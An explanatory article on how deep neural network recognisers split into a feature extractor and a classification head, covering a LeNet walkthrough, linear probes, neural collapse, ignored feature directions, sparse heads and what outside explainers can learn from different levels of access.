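# Feature extraction and classification inside a deep neural network, and how an outside explainer assigns relevance to features

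## What are the two stages of a deep recogniser, and in what sense is it a black box?

A deep recogniser is a neural network with many layers that assigns an input to one of several classes: a picture of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits, a photograph to "cat" or "lorry", a stretch of sound to a spoken word. Its layers fall into two stages. The feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and the classification head turns that list into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the decision. With x for the input,

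f(x) = head(extractor(x)).

Deep neural networks can be very accurate, but the people who rely on them usually cannot tell why a network assigned a particular input to a particular class. An explainer is a separate procedure that accounts for a decision after the network has made it. Many explainers assign each feature a relevance value, a number for how much the feature contributed to the decision under some definition of contribution. Some explainers use only the network's inputs and outputs, so it is unclear how much their relevance values can reveal about feature extraction and classification, the two internal stages they do not observe.

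The division into two stages is older than deep learning. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes how engineers traditionally wrote a new feature extractor by hand for each task and trained only the general-purpose classifier that followed it. Accuracy therefore depended largely on how good the engineers' features were. The paper recommends convolutional networks, in which training on labelled examples sets the weights of both stages.

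### One digit through the network

LeNet-5, the network LeCun and colleagues built for handwritten characters, was the core of a commercial system that read several million bank cheques a day. It is small enough to follow layer by layer. The example here uses the layer sizes from the textbook version in Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, but replaces the sigmoid function with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is more common in later image networks. The input is a handwritten 7 on a 28×28 pixel grid, stored as 784 numbers ranging from 0 for background to 1 for full ink.

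The first operation is a convolution. A kernel, which is a 5×5 grid of weights, lies over a 5×5 patch of the image. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, then adds up the 25 products and a constant called the bias. Suppose the bias is 0 and the kernel has −1 in its two left columns, 0 in the middle and +1 in its two right columns. The sum is 0 on blank background, 10 on the left edge of the 7's stem, where there is ink under the right columns and none under the left, and −10 on the right edge. The same kernel slides over the whole image, and the results form a grid, called a feature map, that shows where the left edges are. The first layer has six kernels and produces six maps. Two pixels of padding on each side of the image keep the maps at 28×28. The layer has only 156 parameters because each kernel uses the same weights at every position.

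These weights are invented, but trained kernels can look much like them. Dive into Deep Learning trained the network on pictures of clothing and found that some maps reproduced the garment's silhouette, while others were active along its left or right edge.

ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, computing max(0, z), so the 10 stays and the −10 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, the stacked layers would amount to a single linear operation.

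Pooling then averages each 2×2 block of a map, which shrinks the map to 14×14 and blurs the exact position of whatever the kernel detected. LeCun and colleagues use the same digit to explain why this blurring helps. A 7 has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke at the bottom. The rough arrangement of these features identifies the digit, but their exact positions vary between examples and could mislead the classifier.

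A second round of the same three operations follows. Each of its 16 kernels covers a 5×5 window on all six maps at once, with 150 weights, so it can respond to a combination of edges such as the corner of the 7. The maps shrink to 10×10, and pooling reduces them to 5×5. Laid end to end, the 16 maps make a vector of 400 numbers. Two dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs followed by ReLU, compress these to 120 and then 84 numbers. A last linear layer computes one score for each digit k,

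z_k = w_k · h + b_k,

where h is the vector of 84 numbers, w_k the list of weights for that digit and b_k its bias. These unnormalised scores are the logits.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the logit is 6 for "7", 3 for "1", 2 for "9" and 0 for each of the other seven digits, the probabilities are 0.92 for "7", 0.05 for "1" and 0.02 for "9". The digits keep the same ranking, and only differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all ten has no effect on the probabilities. "Score" can mean the logit or the probability, and an explainer may give quite different values for the two. For example, raising the logit for "7" from 6 to 7 adds about 0.05 to its probability, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only about 0.001.

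The 1998 network classified characters by distance instead of using a softmax. Its designers drew a stylised 7×12 bitmap of each character by hand (hence the 84 units). The output for each class was the distance between the 84 numbers and that class's bitmap, and the class with the smallest distance was the prediction. So quite different heads can be used with much the same extractor.

### Where the cut falls

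Dive into Deep Learning makes the cut after the second pooling layer, which gives a feature vector of 400 entries and a head of three dense layers. One could just as well cut before the last layer, so that the feature vector has 84 entries and the head is a single linear layer. The choice doesn't change the function f, only how much of the network counts as "classification". The head has 59,134 of the 61,706 parameters under the textbook's cut and 850 under the later one.

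Other architectures suggest a clearer boundary between feature extraction and classification, but in different places. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It ends with 2,048 feature maps, averages each map to one number, and passes the 2,048 numbers through one linear layer and softmax. VGG16, an older network for the same task, ends with three dense layers, which go from 25,088 numbers to 4,096, to 4,096 again, and to 1,000. According to the layer table in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, those three layers hold about 89% of the network's 138 million parameters. *Network In Network* (2013) describes a design with one feature map per class that feeds the average of each map straight into softmax, so it has no trainable parameters after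 the last feature maps.

The cut between feature extraction and classification is partly the choice of the person describing the network, because training adjusts all the layers together regardless of where the cut is placed. Cutting just before the last linear layer has a practical advantage, since each entry of the feature vector then contributes to a logit simply as its value times a weight.

### Two meanings of "feature"

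The literature uses "feature" both for what goes into a recogniser and for what the recogniser computes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a predictor as a function from m input features to a label. For the digit, these are the 784 pixels, or larger regions if one alters pixels in groups. LeCun and colleagues use the word for the edges, corners and stroke ends that the layers detect. The terms "input feature" and "learned feature" distinguish the two uses. A learned feature is one entry of the feature vector, or a weighted combination of entries, which is a direction in the space of such vectors.

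Anyone can change an input feature by painting over it, but changing a learned feature requires changing the input or accessing the network's internals. Input features and learned features also don't correspond one to one. In the LeNet above, each of the 400 entries depends on a window of up to 16×16 pixels, neighbouring windows overlap heavily, and each of the 84 later numbers depends on the entire image.

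*Towards Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Kopčan, 2023) discusses speech as a borderline case. Engineers often feed a network a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, instead of the raw sound. Somebody designed that feature based on how the inner ear works, and an expert can read it, but it is simply the network's input. Learned features have no such background. Kopčan argues for explaining the extractor and the classifier separately, because interpreting an unfamiliar learned feature is a piece of research in its own right, whereas the step from features to decision can be set out as logic.

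### A worked recogniser

Nobody can check an explainer's values for ResNet-50 by hand. A recogniser with three input features makes this possible. Its task is to decide whether a photograph shows a waterbird, and its input features are three image regions, A (the beak), B (the feet) and C (the water), each either visible (1) or hidden (0). The extractor computes two learned features,

h1 = max(0, A + B − 1) and h2 = C,

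and the head computes

score = 3·h1 + 2·h2,

with the output "waterbird" when the score is at least 2.5. The first learned feature is a ReLU unit like those in LeNet, with weights of 1 on the beak and the feet and a bias of −1. It is 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. The second passes the water through unchanged. There is only one score and no softmax, so the score plays the part of a logit.

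| A (beak) | B (feet) | C (water) | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | waterbird |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | waterbird |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | other |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | other |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | other |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |

The example includes water because real recognisers respond to backgrounds. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier for wolves and huskies that recognised a wolf solely by the snow behind it. The on-off switches are an idealisation, because a hidden region of a photograph always has to be filled with something else.

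### Black boxes and levels of access

People call a recogniser a black box for two largely unrelated reasons. One is that its owner does not disclose how it works. Guidotti and colleagues cite COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret of the company Northpointe. Journalists at ProPublica could still compare the scores with who later reoffended, and they reported a strong ethnic bias.

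The other reason is that people cannot understand the recogniser even when they can see all of its workings. The survey's formal definition uses this sense, calling a predictor a black box because humans cannot understand the reasoning behind it. The textbook's LeNet takes 416,520 multiplications and additions to classify one image, and ResNet-50 takes 3.8 billion. Someone could print every intermediate number and still not understand the reasoning. If the worked recogniser were kept secret, publishing its few lines of arithmetic would be enough to stop it being a black box, whereas publishing ResNet-50's weights leaves it as hard to understand as before.

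Unreadability is why people want explainers at all, but secrecy determines which explainers they can run. In what follows, a "black box" is a recogniser whose inputs and outputs one can observe and whose weights and inner values one cannot. Access comes in degrees, and the worked recogniser shows what each level yields for the full image:

| Level of access | What an explainer receives |
|---|---|
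| Label only | "waterbird" |
| Scores | 5 |
| Feature vector | h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, with the score |
| Weights and gradients | all the formulas, and the slope of the score in A, B and C (3, 3 and 2) |

An outside explainer that sees only labels cannot detect the water's effect, because hiding the water in the full image leaves the output at "waterbird". With scores, it can detect the effect, because the score drops from 5 to 3. Access to the feature vector also shows where in the network a change takes place. For example, hiding the beak changes h1 from 1 to 0 and leaves h2 unchanged. Scores alone cannot show this, because a recogniser whose extractor computed the single number 3·max(0, A + B − 1) + 2·C, and whose head only compared that number with 2.5, would produce the same eight scores.

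An explainer with access to the network's weights can use gradients, the rates at which the score changes with small changes in each input feature. In *Fuzzy Logic Function as a Post-hoc Explanator of the Nonlinear Classifier*, Klimo and Králik (2024) distinguish gradient methods, which depend on the network's internals, from perturbation methods. Perturbation methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they work on any recogniser. Gradients can also be estimated from scores alone by changing each input feature slightly in turn, but this takes 785 runs for a digit and about 150,000 for a 224×224-pixel colour photograph. With the weights, it takes one forward and one backward pass. Klimo and Králik's own explainer, a fuzzy-logic classifier that runs beside the head, needs the feature vector, and its best-performing version also needs gradients.

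Guidotti and colleagues raise two further questions about access: whether one can query the recogniser at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether one knows all the input features it uses. They leave both aside because they found too little written on either. The first question matters for perturbation methods because they cannot work from past decisions alone.

### Explaining one decision or the whole recogniser

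An explainer's task can be local or global. The local task, which Guidotti and colleagues call outcome explanation, is to give the reasons for the recogniser's output on one particular input. The global task, which they call model explanation, is to explain the recogniser as a whole with an understandable model that imitates it on every input.

For the photograph with the beak hidden, a local account would be that the score is 2, all of it from the water, and that the output is "other" because h1 is 0. A global account has to cover all eight rows of the table. It would be that the output is "waterbird" exactly when beak and feet are both visible, and that the water adds 2 to the score without changing the output. With three regions, one can work this out by listing every case. A digit whose 784 pixels can each be visible or hidden has about 10^236 versions, so any global account of a real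 recogniser has to compress the list of cases, and most relevance values are local. Local values hold for the given input and may not hold for a similar one. For example, hiding the beak lowers the score from 5 to 2 in the full image but changes nothing in an image where the feet are already hidden.

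## How does the feature extractor come to produce features the head can use?

Training starts with random weights in the extractor and the head and adjusts them together to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the correct labels. Nobody specifies which features the extractor should compute. The extractor affects the loss only through the features it passes to the head, so the head's weights determine which changes in those features reduce the loss.

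### The gradient that reaches the extractor

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, L = −log p_t, where p_t is the network's probability for the true class t. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For a linear head the logits are z = Wh + b, with the weight lists w_k as the rows of W. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

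The slope of L in the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Since z_k changes with h at the rate w_k, the chain rule gives the gradient on the feature vector:

∂L/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k = Wᵀ(p − y).

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it pushes h along the weights of the true class with strength 1 − p_t and away from the weights of each wrong class with strength p_k. The handwritten 7 had probabilities of 0.92 for "7", 0.05 for "1" and 0.02 for "9". Gradient descent therefore pushes its feature vector along w_7 with strength 0.08, away from w_1 with strength 0.05, and away from w_9 with strength 0.02.

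A gradient descent step on h is easy to compute when the head has two classes, no biases and W equal to the identity matrix, so that each logit is one entry of h. Let h = (1, 1) and let the first class be the true one. The probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). A step of size 1 moves h to (1.5, 0.5). The logits now differ by 1, so the probability of the true class rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. The second step is smaller because the error is smaller, and it moves h to about (1.77, 0.23) and the probability to about 0.82.

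The head changes at the same time. The gradient on W is (p − y)hᵀ, so the first step changes the true class's weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) and the other class's weights from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). Feature vectors and the weights of their class move towards each other. After this step, with both changes, the logits are 2.5 and −0.5, and the true class's probability is 0.95.

In a real network, training cannot change h directly. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the layers, and each training step changes kernels that are applied to every image. A change that helps classify one image of a 7 also shifts the features of every other digit image, so the kernels come to detect patterns that reduce the loss over the whole training set. The gradient has no term for what a feature represents. In the worked recogniser, where the head multiplies h1 by 3 and h2 by 2, a training step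 that raises the score of a waterbird photograph would push both features up in the ratio 3 to 2, even though h1 responds to the bird and h2 to the water.

### How separation builds up over the layers

Because the last layer is linear, training pushes the final feature vectors to be linearly separable, meaning that weighted sums of their entries can tell the classes apart. The loss does not require this of the earlier layers. To test how separable the features are at each layer, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer's output. Each probe is trained to predict the same classes as the network, but its gradient does not reach the network's weights. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima.

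Their first test used a small convolutional network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Even before training, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at every layer with one small exception. Some of the gain in separability thus comes from passing the data through random nonlinear layers, so seeing what training adds requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

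Their ResNet-50, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, gives a clearer picture because the task is much harder. Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map to a single number before fitting the probe, and measured the error on images held out from training:

| Position in ResNet-50 | Numbers per image | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| After block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
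| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The averaging puts the early layers at a disadvantage, because the position of an edge matters there, and the later probes have more inputs. The extra inputs can't explain the whole trend, though, because the error hardly changed at the first two places where the number of maps doubles (88% to 87%, then 76% to 77%) and fell steadily between them.

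A deep network turns class information already in the pixels into a form that a linear head can use. Its later layers compute everything from the pixels, so they cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal code. The printout has at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the photograph. A low probe error shows that a layer contains the class information in this usable form, but not that the network's later layers rely on the same directions as the probe.

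He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured separation without fitting a classifier. At each layer they computed SS_w, a matrix for how much the vectors vary within their classes, and SS_b, a matrix for how much the class means differ from one another. Their measure, the separation fuzziness, is

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries and ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. With a single feature, D is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. If two equally large classes have means of −1 and +1 and each has a variance of 1, D is 1. Halving the spread of each class reduces D to 0.25.

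He and Su trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, using three optimisers. In all nine networks D fell by nearly the same factor ρ at each layer,

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0,

and the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. Nineteen such layers reduce it to about 2% of its value in the raw pixels. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks and, block by block, in residual ones, though somewhat less cleanly.

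This regularity emerges over long training. At the start, D can even rise from layer to layer. The lower layers then improve first, and the upper ones catch up. In the 20-layer network, the law began to hold at around epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Adding layers does not always help. The 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones, and the best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

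Layers don't have to contribute equally. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) shows which combinations of nonlinearity and training noise make the shallow or the deep layers learn more effectively. This noise includes noise in the data and randomness from the learning rate, the batch size and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The paper reproduces these patterns with a mechanical model, a chain of blocks joined by springs, in which each spring's stretch represents the separation one layer achieves.

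If every layer contributes equally, no natural point separates feature extraction from classification, but other work does find one. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) builds on the Tunnel Effect, which Masarczyk and colleagues described in 2023. In the networks Masarczyk and colleagues studied, the first layers made the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, compressed the result with little effect on accuracy. The tunnel starts after the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the full network's accuracy. By this standard, Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 has practically no tunnel. Its last probe is 69% accurate and the one before it 61%, which is less than 95% of even the last probe's accuracy. This fits Masarczyk and colleagues' finding that the split depends on how the network's capacity compares with the difficulty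 of the task.

Sciandra and colleagues look for the split between extractor and classifier during training. After each epoch, they use 5% of the training images to compute the ratio of total within-class variance to total between-class variance at every layer. They label a layer as part of the extractor if this ratio has risen since the first epoch and as classifier-like if it has fallen. Once the labels have stayed the same for 15 epochs, they remove the layers after the split, attach a small head and continue training. The reduced networks had far fewer parameters than the full ones and roughly the same accuracy.

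A rising ratio in the early layers is consistent with He and Su's finding that separation improves at every layer. Sciandra and colleagues' ratio includes spread in all directions, whereas D includes only the spread along directions in which the class means differ. An early layer can therefore spread the images of a class further apart overall and still make the classes easier to separate.

### Neural collapse

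Training usually continues after the network has classified every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy gradient does not vanish until the probabilities reach 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this last phase. They found that the final feature vectors and the linear head converge to a simple, symmetric arrangement, which they call neural collapse. It has four properties:

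1. Variability collapse (NC1): the feature vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
2. Equal spacing (NC2): measured from the average of all feature vectors, the class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest that C classes allow. Its cosine is −1/(C − 1). The technical name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
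3. Self-duality (NC3): the head's weights for each class converge to the class mean, apart from a common scale.
4. Nearest class centre (NC4): the head's decision comes down to choosing the class whose mean is closest to the feature vector.

With two classes, the means point in opposite directions. With three, they are 120° apart, and with the ten digits, about 96°. Because the ten means add up to zero, they span at most nine dimensions, so a fully collapsed digit recogniser would use only nine of the 84 available dimensions to distinguish its training images.

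Papyan and colleagues prove that the third and fourth properties follow from the first two if the head is the best linear classifier for the features. The step to the nearest class centre is short. With features measured from the overall average, the squared distance from h to a class mean μ_k is

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·μ_k + ‖μ_k‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too when all the means have the same length. The closest mean is then the one with the largest h·μ_k. If the weights point along the means, that class also has the largest logit. A collapsed softmax head therefore works much like the distance-based head of the 1998 network, but with learned class means instead of hand-drawn bitmaps.

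Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three architectures at various learning rates on seven image collections. They report all four trends throughout, continuing long after the training error had reached zero. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, typically by about a third of a percentage point. It fell in the other three, including two of the three ImageNet networks (from 65.0% to 62.4% in the worst case). They had selected the learning rate by test error at the last epoch, which biases this comparison towards long training. The evidence that collapse itself improves accuracy on new images is therefore weak.

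Something similar happens in networks that predict quantities instead of classes. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found that the features in the upper layers shrink to about as many dimensions as there are quantities to predict. A network that estimates a person's age from a photograph predicts one quantity, so its upper-layer features would shrink to about one dimension. In both kinds of network, the form of the output limits how much of the variation among inputs remains in the final features.

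### When collapse sets in and where it fails

Early proofs of neural collapse treated the feature vectors as free variables that training could place anywhere. They showed that collapse minimises the loss, but left out the extractor and the data. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) include both in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, for a network with one hidden layer. They analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps from small initial weights, using cross-entropy and no explicit penalty on the weights. Early in training, the hidden units align with the training data of particular classes, which makes the features of different classes orthogonal. Later, gradient descent's tendency to enlarge the margin between classes pulls the features within each class together.

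The end state differs somewhat from the one Papyan and colleagues describe. Features of the same class fall on one line instead of at a single point, and the class means are at right angles to each other because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. If the class means have equal length, subtracting the overall mean restores the equal spacing. The proof also makes the strong assumption that any two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. Digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1 violate this assumption because their inner products are never negative. Min and colleagues report that simple real data satisfy it approximately and give results that match the theorem.

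A network can classify all its training images correctly long before it collapses. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, counted a network as collapsed when its within-class variation fell below 1% of its between-class variation. A fully connected network with five hidden layers classified all its MNIST training images correctly from epoch 10, but with cross-entropy alone the ratio stayed above 7.6% for 600 epochs. When Rupa instead switched after 200 epochs to mean squared error, which penalises the squared difference between the outputs and the 0/1 labels, the network collapsed at around epoch 300.

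Papyan and colleagues observed collapse under cross-entropy within 350 epochs, but they used a different optimiser and tracked a continuing decline instead of setting a fixed threshold. Whether a network counts as collapsed depends on the threshold chosen, and perfect training accuracy is little evidence either way.

In Rupa's experiments, collapse came fastest with a moderate amount of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. A fifth of that amount delayed collapse by about 90 epochs, and ten times that amount prevented it in all three runs. Collapse occurred when the average length of the feature vectors had shrunk to a value that depended on the network and the dataset, about 1.05 for this network and 5.87 for a small residual network on the same digits. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, their length returned to the same value. Rupa treats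 this length as a marker of the collapsed state, since it changes along with the collapse and gives little advance warning. Most of these results come from three runs per setting.

In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain that training with cross-entropy often doesn't reach full neural collapse because a network can reduce the loss by making its feature vectors longer without improving their directions. In the two-class example, multiplying h = (1.5, 0.5) by 10 raises the probability of the true class from 0.73 to 0.99995 without changing the angle. Koromilas and colleagues prevent this by scaling all features and class weights to length 1, and they add two new losses that compare more examples at once or separate attraction from repulsion. Networks trained this way came within 5% of ideal collapse on the paper's measures. On four of five measures,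 they also matched the collapse that cross-entropy eventually reached, in under 7.5% of the training steps.

The symmetric arrangement also depends on the classes being equal in size. Papyan and colleagues balanced their training sets, and Koromilas and colleagues note that imbalance distorts the spacing of the means and slows convergence. For example, in a recogniser trained on many ducks and few grebes, the two class means may differ in length or in their distances from the other class means.

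Another limit is that collapse on training images may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images do not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues found that the head came to assign test images to the class with the nearest centre. These findings are compatible because a feature vector can be closest to one class centre and still be far from it.

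### What the learned features respond to

Separation and collapse describe how the classes lie relative to one another, but not what in the image makes a particular feature large. Network dissection studies this one unit at a time, using images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, materials and colours. It compares the area where a unit's feature map is strongest with each outlined area. If that area overlaps well with the outlined wheels, for example, the unit counts as a wheel detector.

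In the worked recogniser, the method would easily label h2 as "water". Labelling h1 is harder because it is active only when beak and feet are both visible, and neither outline alone matches that condition. A correct label can also be incomplete, since a unit that responds most strongly to wheels may respond more weakly to coins and clock faces, and those weaker responses still contribute to the logits.

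A linear head can work just as well with units that aren't readable. If we replace h1 and h2 with g1 = h1 + h2 and g2 = h1 − h2, the head can compute 2.5·g1 + 0.5·g2, which equals 3·h1 + 2·h2. All eight scores in the table stay the same, but each unit now mixes the bird with the water. Training on labels therefore doesn't favor the readable version. In the hidden layers, ReLU makes single units somewhat special because it acts on each one separately. But a readable feature may still be a direction rather than a single unit, and methods such as sparse autoencoders search for such directions.

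Researchers also dispute whether networks trained on photographs rely mainly on texture, such as fur or elephant skin, or on shape. Part of the disagreement is over how to test this. In one method, researchers give the network an image with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and record whether it classifies the image as "cat" or "elephant". In another, they remove or weaken one cue at a time and measure how much performance drops.

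These tests can give different impressions of the same network. Suppose texture adds 3 to a class's logit and shape adds 2.5. On the conflicting image, "elephant" gets 3 from texture and "cat" gets 2.5 from shape, so the network chooses "elephant" every time and appears to ignore shape. On an ordinary image of an elephant, removing texture lowers the "elephant" logit by 3 and removing shape lowers it by 2.5, which suggests that the network relies on both almost equally. The conflict test only shows which cue adds more, so even a strong preference for texture is poor evidence that shape is missing from the feature vector.

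### Frozen extractors

An extractor trained on one task can often serve another. Alain and Bengio cite earlier findings that the first layers of image networks are fairly general and the last layers are specific to their dataset, with a gradual transition over several layers. This makes it practical to train a large extractor once, freeze its weights and fit only a small head for each new task. With the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 and ten new classes, a linear head has 20,490 parameters. The head is the same device as a probe, but it is used to make the network's decision. Refitting the head can also change which of the fixed features the network relies on.

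During this kind of training, the gradient Wᵀ(p − y) stops at the feature vector, so the head can use only the features the extractor already produces. If someone freezes the extractor from the worked example and trains a new head to distinguish photographs showing only the beak from photographs showing only the feet, both kinds give h1 = 0, and the water contributes the same h2 to each. Their feature vectors are identical, so no head of any size can tell them apart.

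Collapse creates the same problem on a larger scale. If all training images of a 7 end up at one point, a new head cannot use their features to separate sevens with a crossbar from sevens without one. This may be why *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* also found settings in which more collapse went with worse results on new tasks. Koromilas and colleagues, however, used losses that produce more collapse than ordinary cross-entropy, and the resulting features did better on new tasks, by a relative 5.5% on average. But these losses also change other aspects of training, so the improvement may not come from the collapse. Results also depend heavily on whether the new task cuts across the old classes or divides them more finely.

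Koromilas and colleagues also question whether a frozen extractor needs a trained head when the classes stay the same. They studied supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the feature vectors of images with the same label together and pushes the others apart. The usual procedure discards the last part of the trained network, freezes the rest and fits a linear head by cross-entropy. They instead kept the last part and assigned each image to the class whose mean feature vector was most similar to the image's own. This method matched the fitted head's accuracy and saved hours of training on large datasets.

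## How does the classification head use the features, and which does it leave unused?

A linear head only multiplies and adds, so each of its scores splits exactly into one part per learned feature and a bias. For class k,

z_k = Σ_j w_kj·h_j + b_k,

and the product w_kj·h_j is the contribution of feature j. In the full photograph of the worked recogniser, h1 and h2 are both 1. The contributions are 3·1 = 3 from h1 and 2·1 = 2 from h2, and they add up to the score of 5. Hiding the beak changes them to 0 and 2. The weights are the same for every photograph, whereas the contributions vary.

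A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured from. Suppose nine in ten photographs in a collection show water, so that h2 averages 0.9. Compared with a photograph that has no water, the water in the full photograph contributes 2. Compared with the average, it contributes 2·(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and the other 1.8 becomes part of the bias, so the score is still 5.

With several classes, a feature can contribute a lot to the winning logit and nothing to the decision. The handwritten 7 had a logit of 6 for "7" and 3 for "1". The lead of 3 is

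z_7 − z_1 = Σ_j (w_7j − w_1j)·h_j + b_7 − b_1,

so only differences between the two classes' weights matter. Suppose a feature for vertical strokes has the value 2 and a weight of 1.5 for both digits. It contributes 3 to each logit and 0 to the lead. A feature for the top bar, with the value 1 and weights of 2 for "7" and −1 for "1", contributes only 2 to the logit for "7" but accounts for the whole lead. The comparison with "9" involves different weight differences, so other features may decide it. One could even add the same list of numbers to the weights of all ten digits, which would change the contributions to every logit without changing any probability.

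The recogniser in the worked example compares its single score with 2.5, which is equivalent to having a second class, "other", whose score is always 2.5. The full photograph scores 2.5 more than "other". Hiding the water reduces this margin to 0.5.

### Directions the head ignores

The head of ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. Its weight matrix W has 1,000 rows, so its rank is at most 1,000, and the vectors v with Wv = 0 fill at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions. Adding such a vector to the features changes no logit, because

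W(h + v) + b = Wh + b.

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With 1,000 classes, at most 999 of these differences are independent, so at least 1,049 dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional feature space have no effect on the probabilities. In a digit recogniser with 84 features and ten classes, at least 74 dimensions have no effect on the logits, and at least 75 have no effect on the probabilities.

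An ignored dimension is usually a combination of changes to the feature vector that cancel out in the score, rather than a single entry. In the worked recogniser, raising h1 by 0.2 and lowering h2 by 0.3 gives (1.2, 0.7), and the score is still 3.6 + 1.4 = 5. This extractor never produces such a vector, though, and its four possible outputs have four different scores, so the head loses no information. The count of 1,048 ignored dimensions likewise comes from algebra alone. How much the head discards depends on how much the features of real images vary in those dimensions.

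Features also vary in the dimensions that the classification head ignores, and this variation is informative. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) flags an input as unfamiliar when an unusually large part of its feature vector lies in those dimensions. *ViM* (2022) also notes that this part helps detect unfamiliar inputs, although it doesn't affect the classification. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines a linear layer that follows the extractor during training without labels. On every dataset except ImageNet, the part of the features that this layer ignored was more useful for later classification than the layer's output. The layer was trained for a different objective than a classification head, so the result may not fully apply to one.

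A head with more classes than features need not leave any part of the feature vector unused. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, discuss a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolutions) with 768 features and 1,000 classes. Its logits can preserve the entire feature vector, but its highest probability, which people often use to measure confidence, is a single number. For any given image, small changes to the features along 767 of 768 independent directions leave that number almost unchanged. The remaining direction differs from image to image.

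Shin and Kim then tested whether the rest of the vector could reveal errors. They removed the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and measured how far the remainder of a new image's vector lay from those of its predicted class. Combining this distance with the highest probability separated right from wrong predictions at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains were small where the probability already worked well, for example 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points in two versions of one network.

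### Heads that use few features

Even a head that ignores half the dimensions is hard to read, since ResNet-50's has about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, froze the extractor and fitted a new head with most weights equal to zero. They used the elastic net, which adds a penalty to the classification loss:

λ·[(1 − α)/2 · Σ w² + α · Σ |w|].

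The squared term shrinks large weights but has almost no slope near zero. The absolute term has the same slope at every size, so it moves a weight to zero unless the loss has a steeper slope in the other direction. For example, with squared-error loss, α = 1 and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 3 becomes 2.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.

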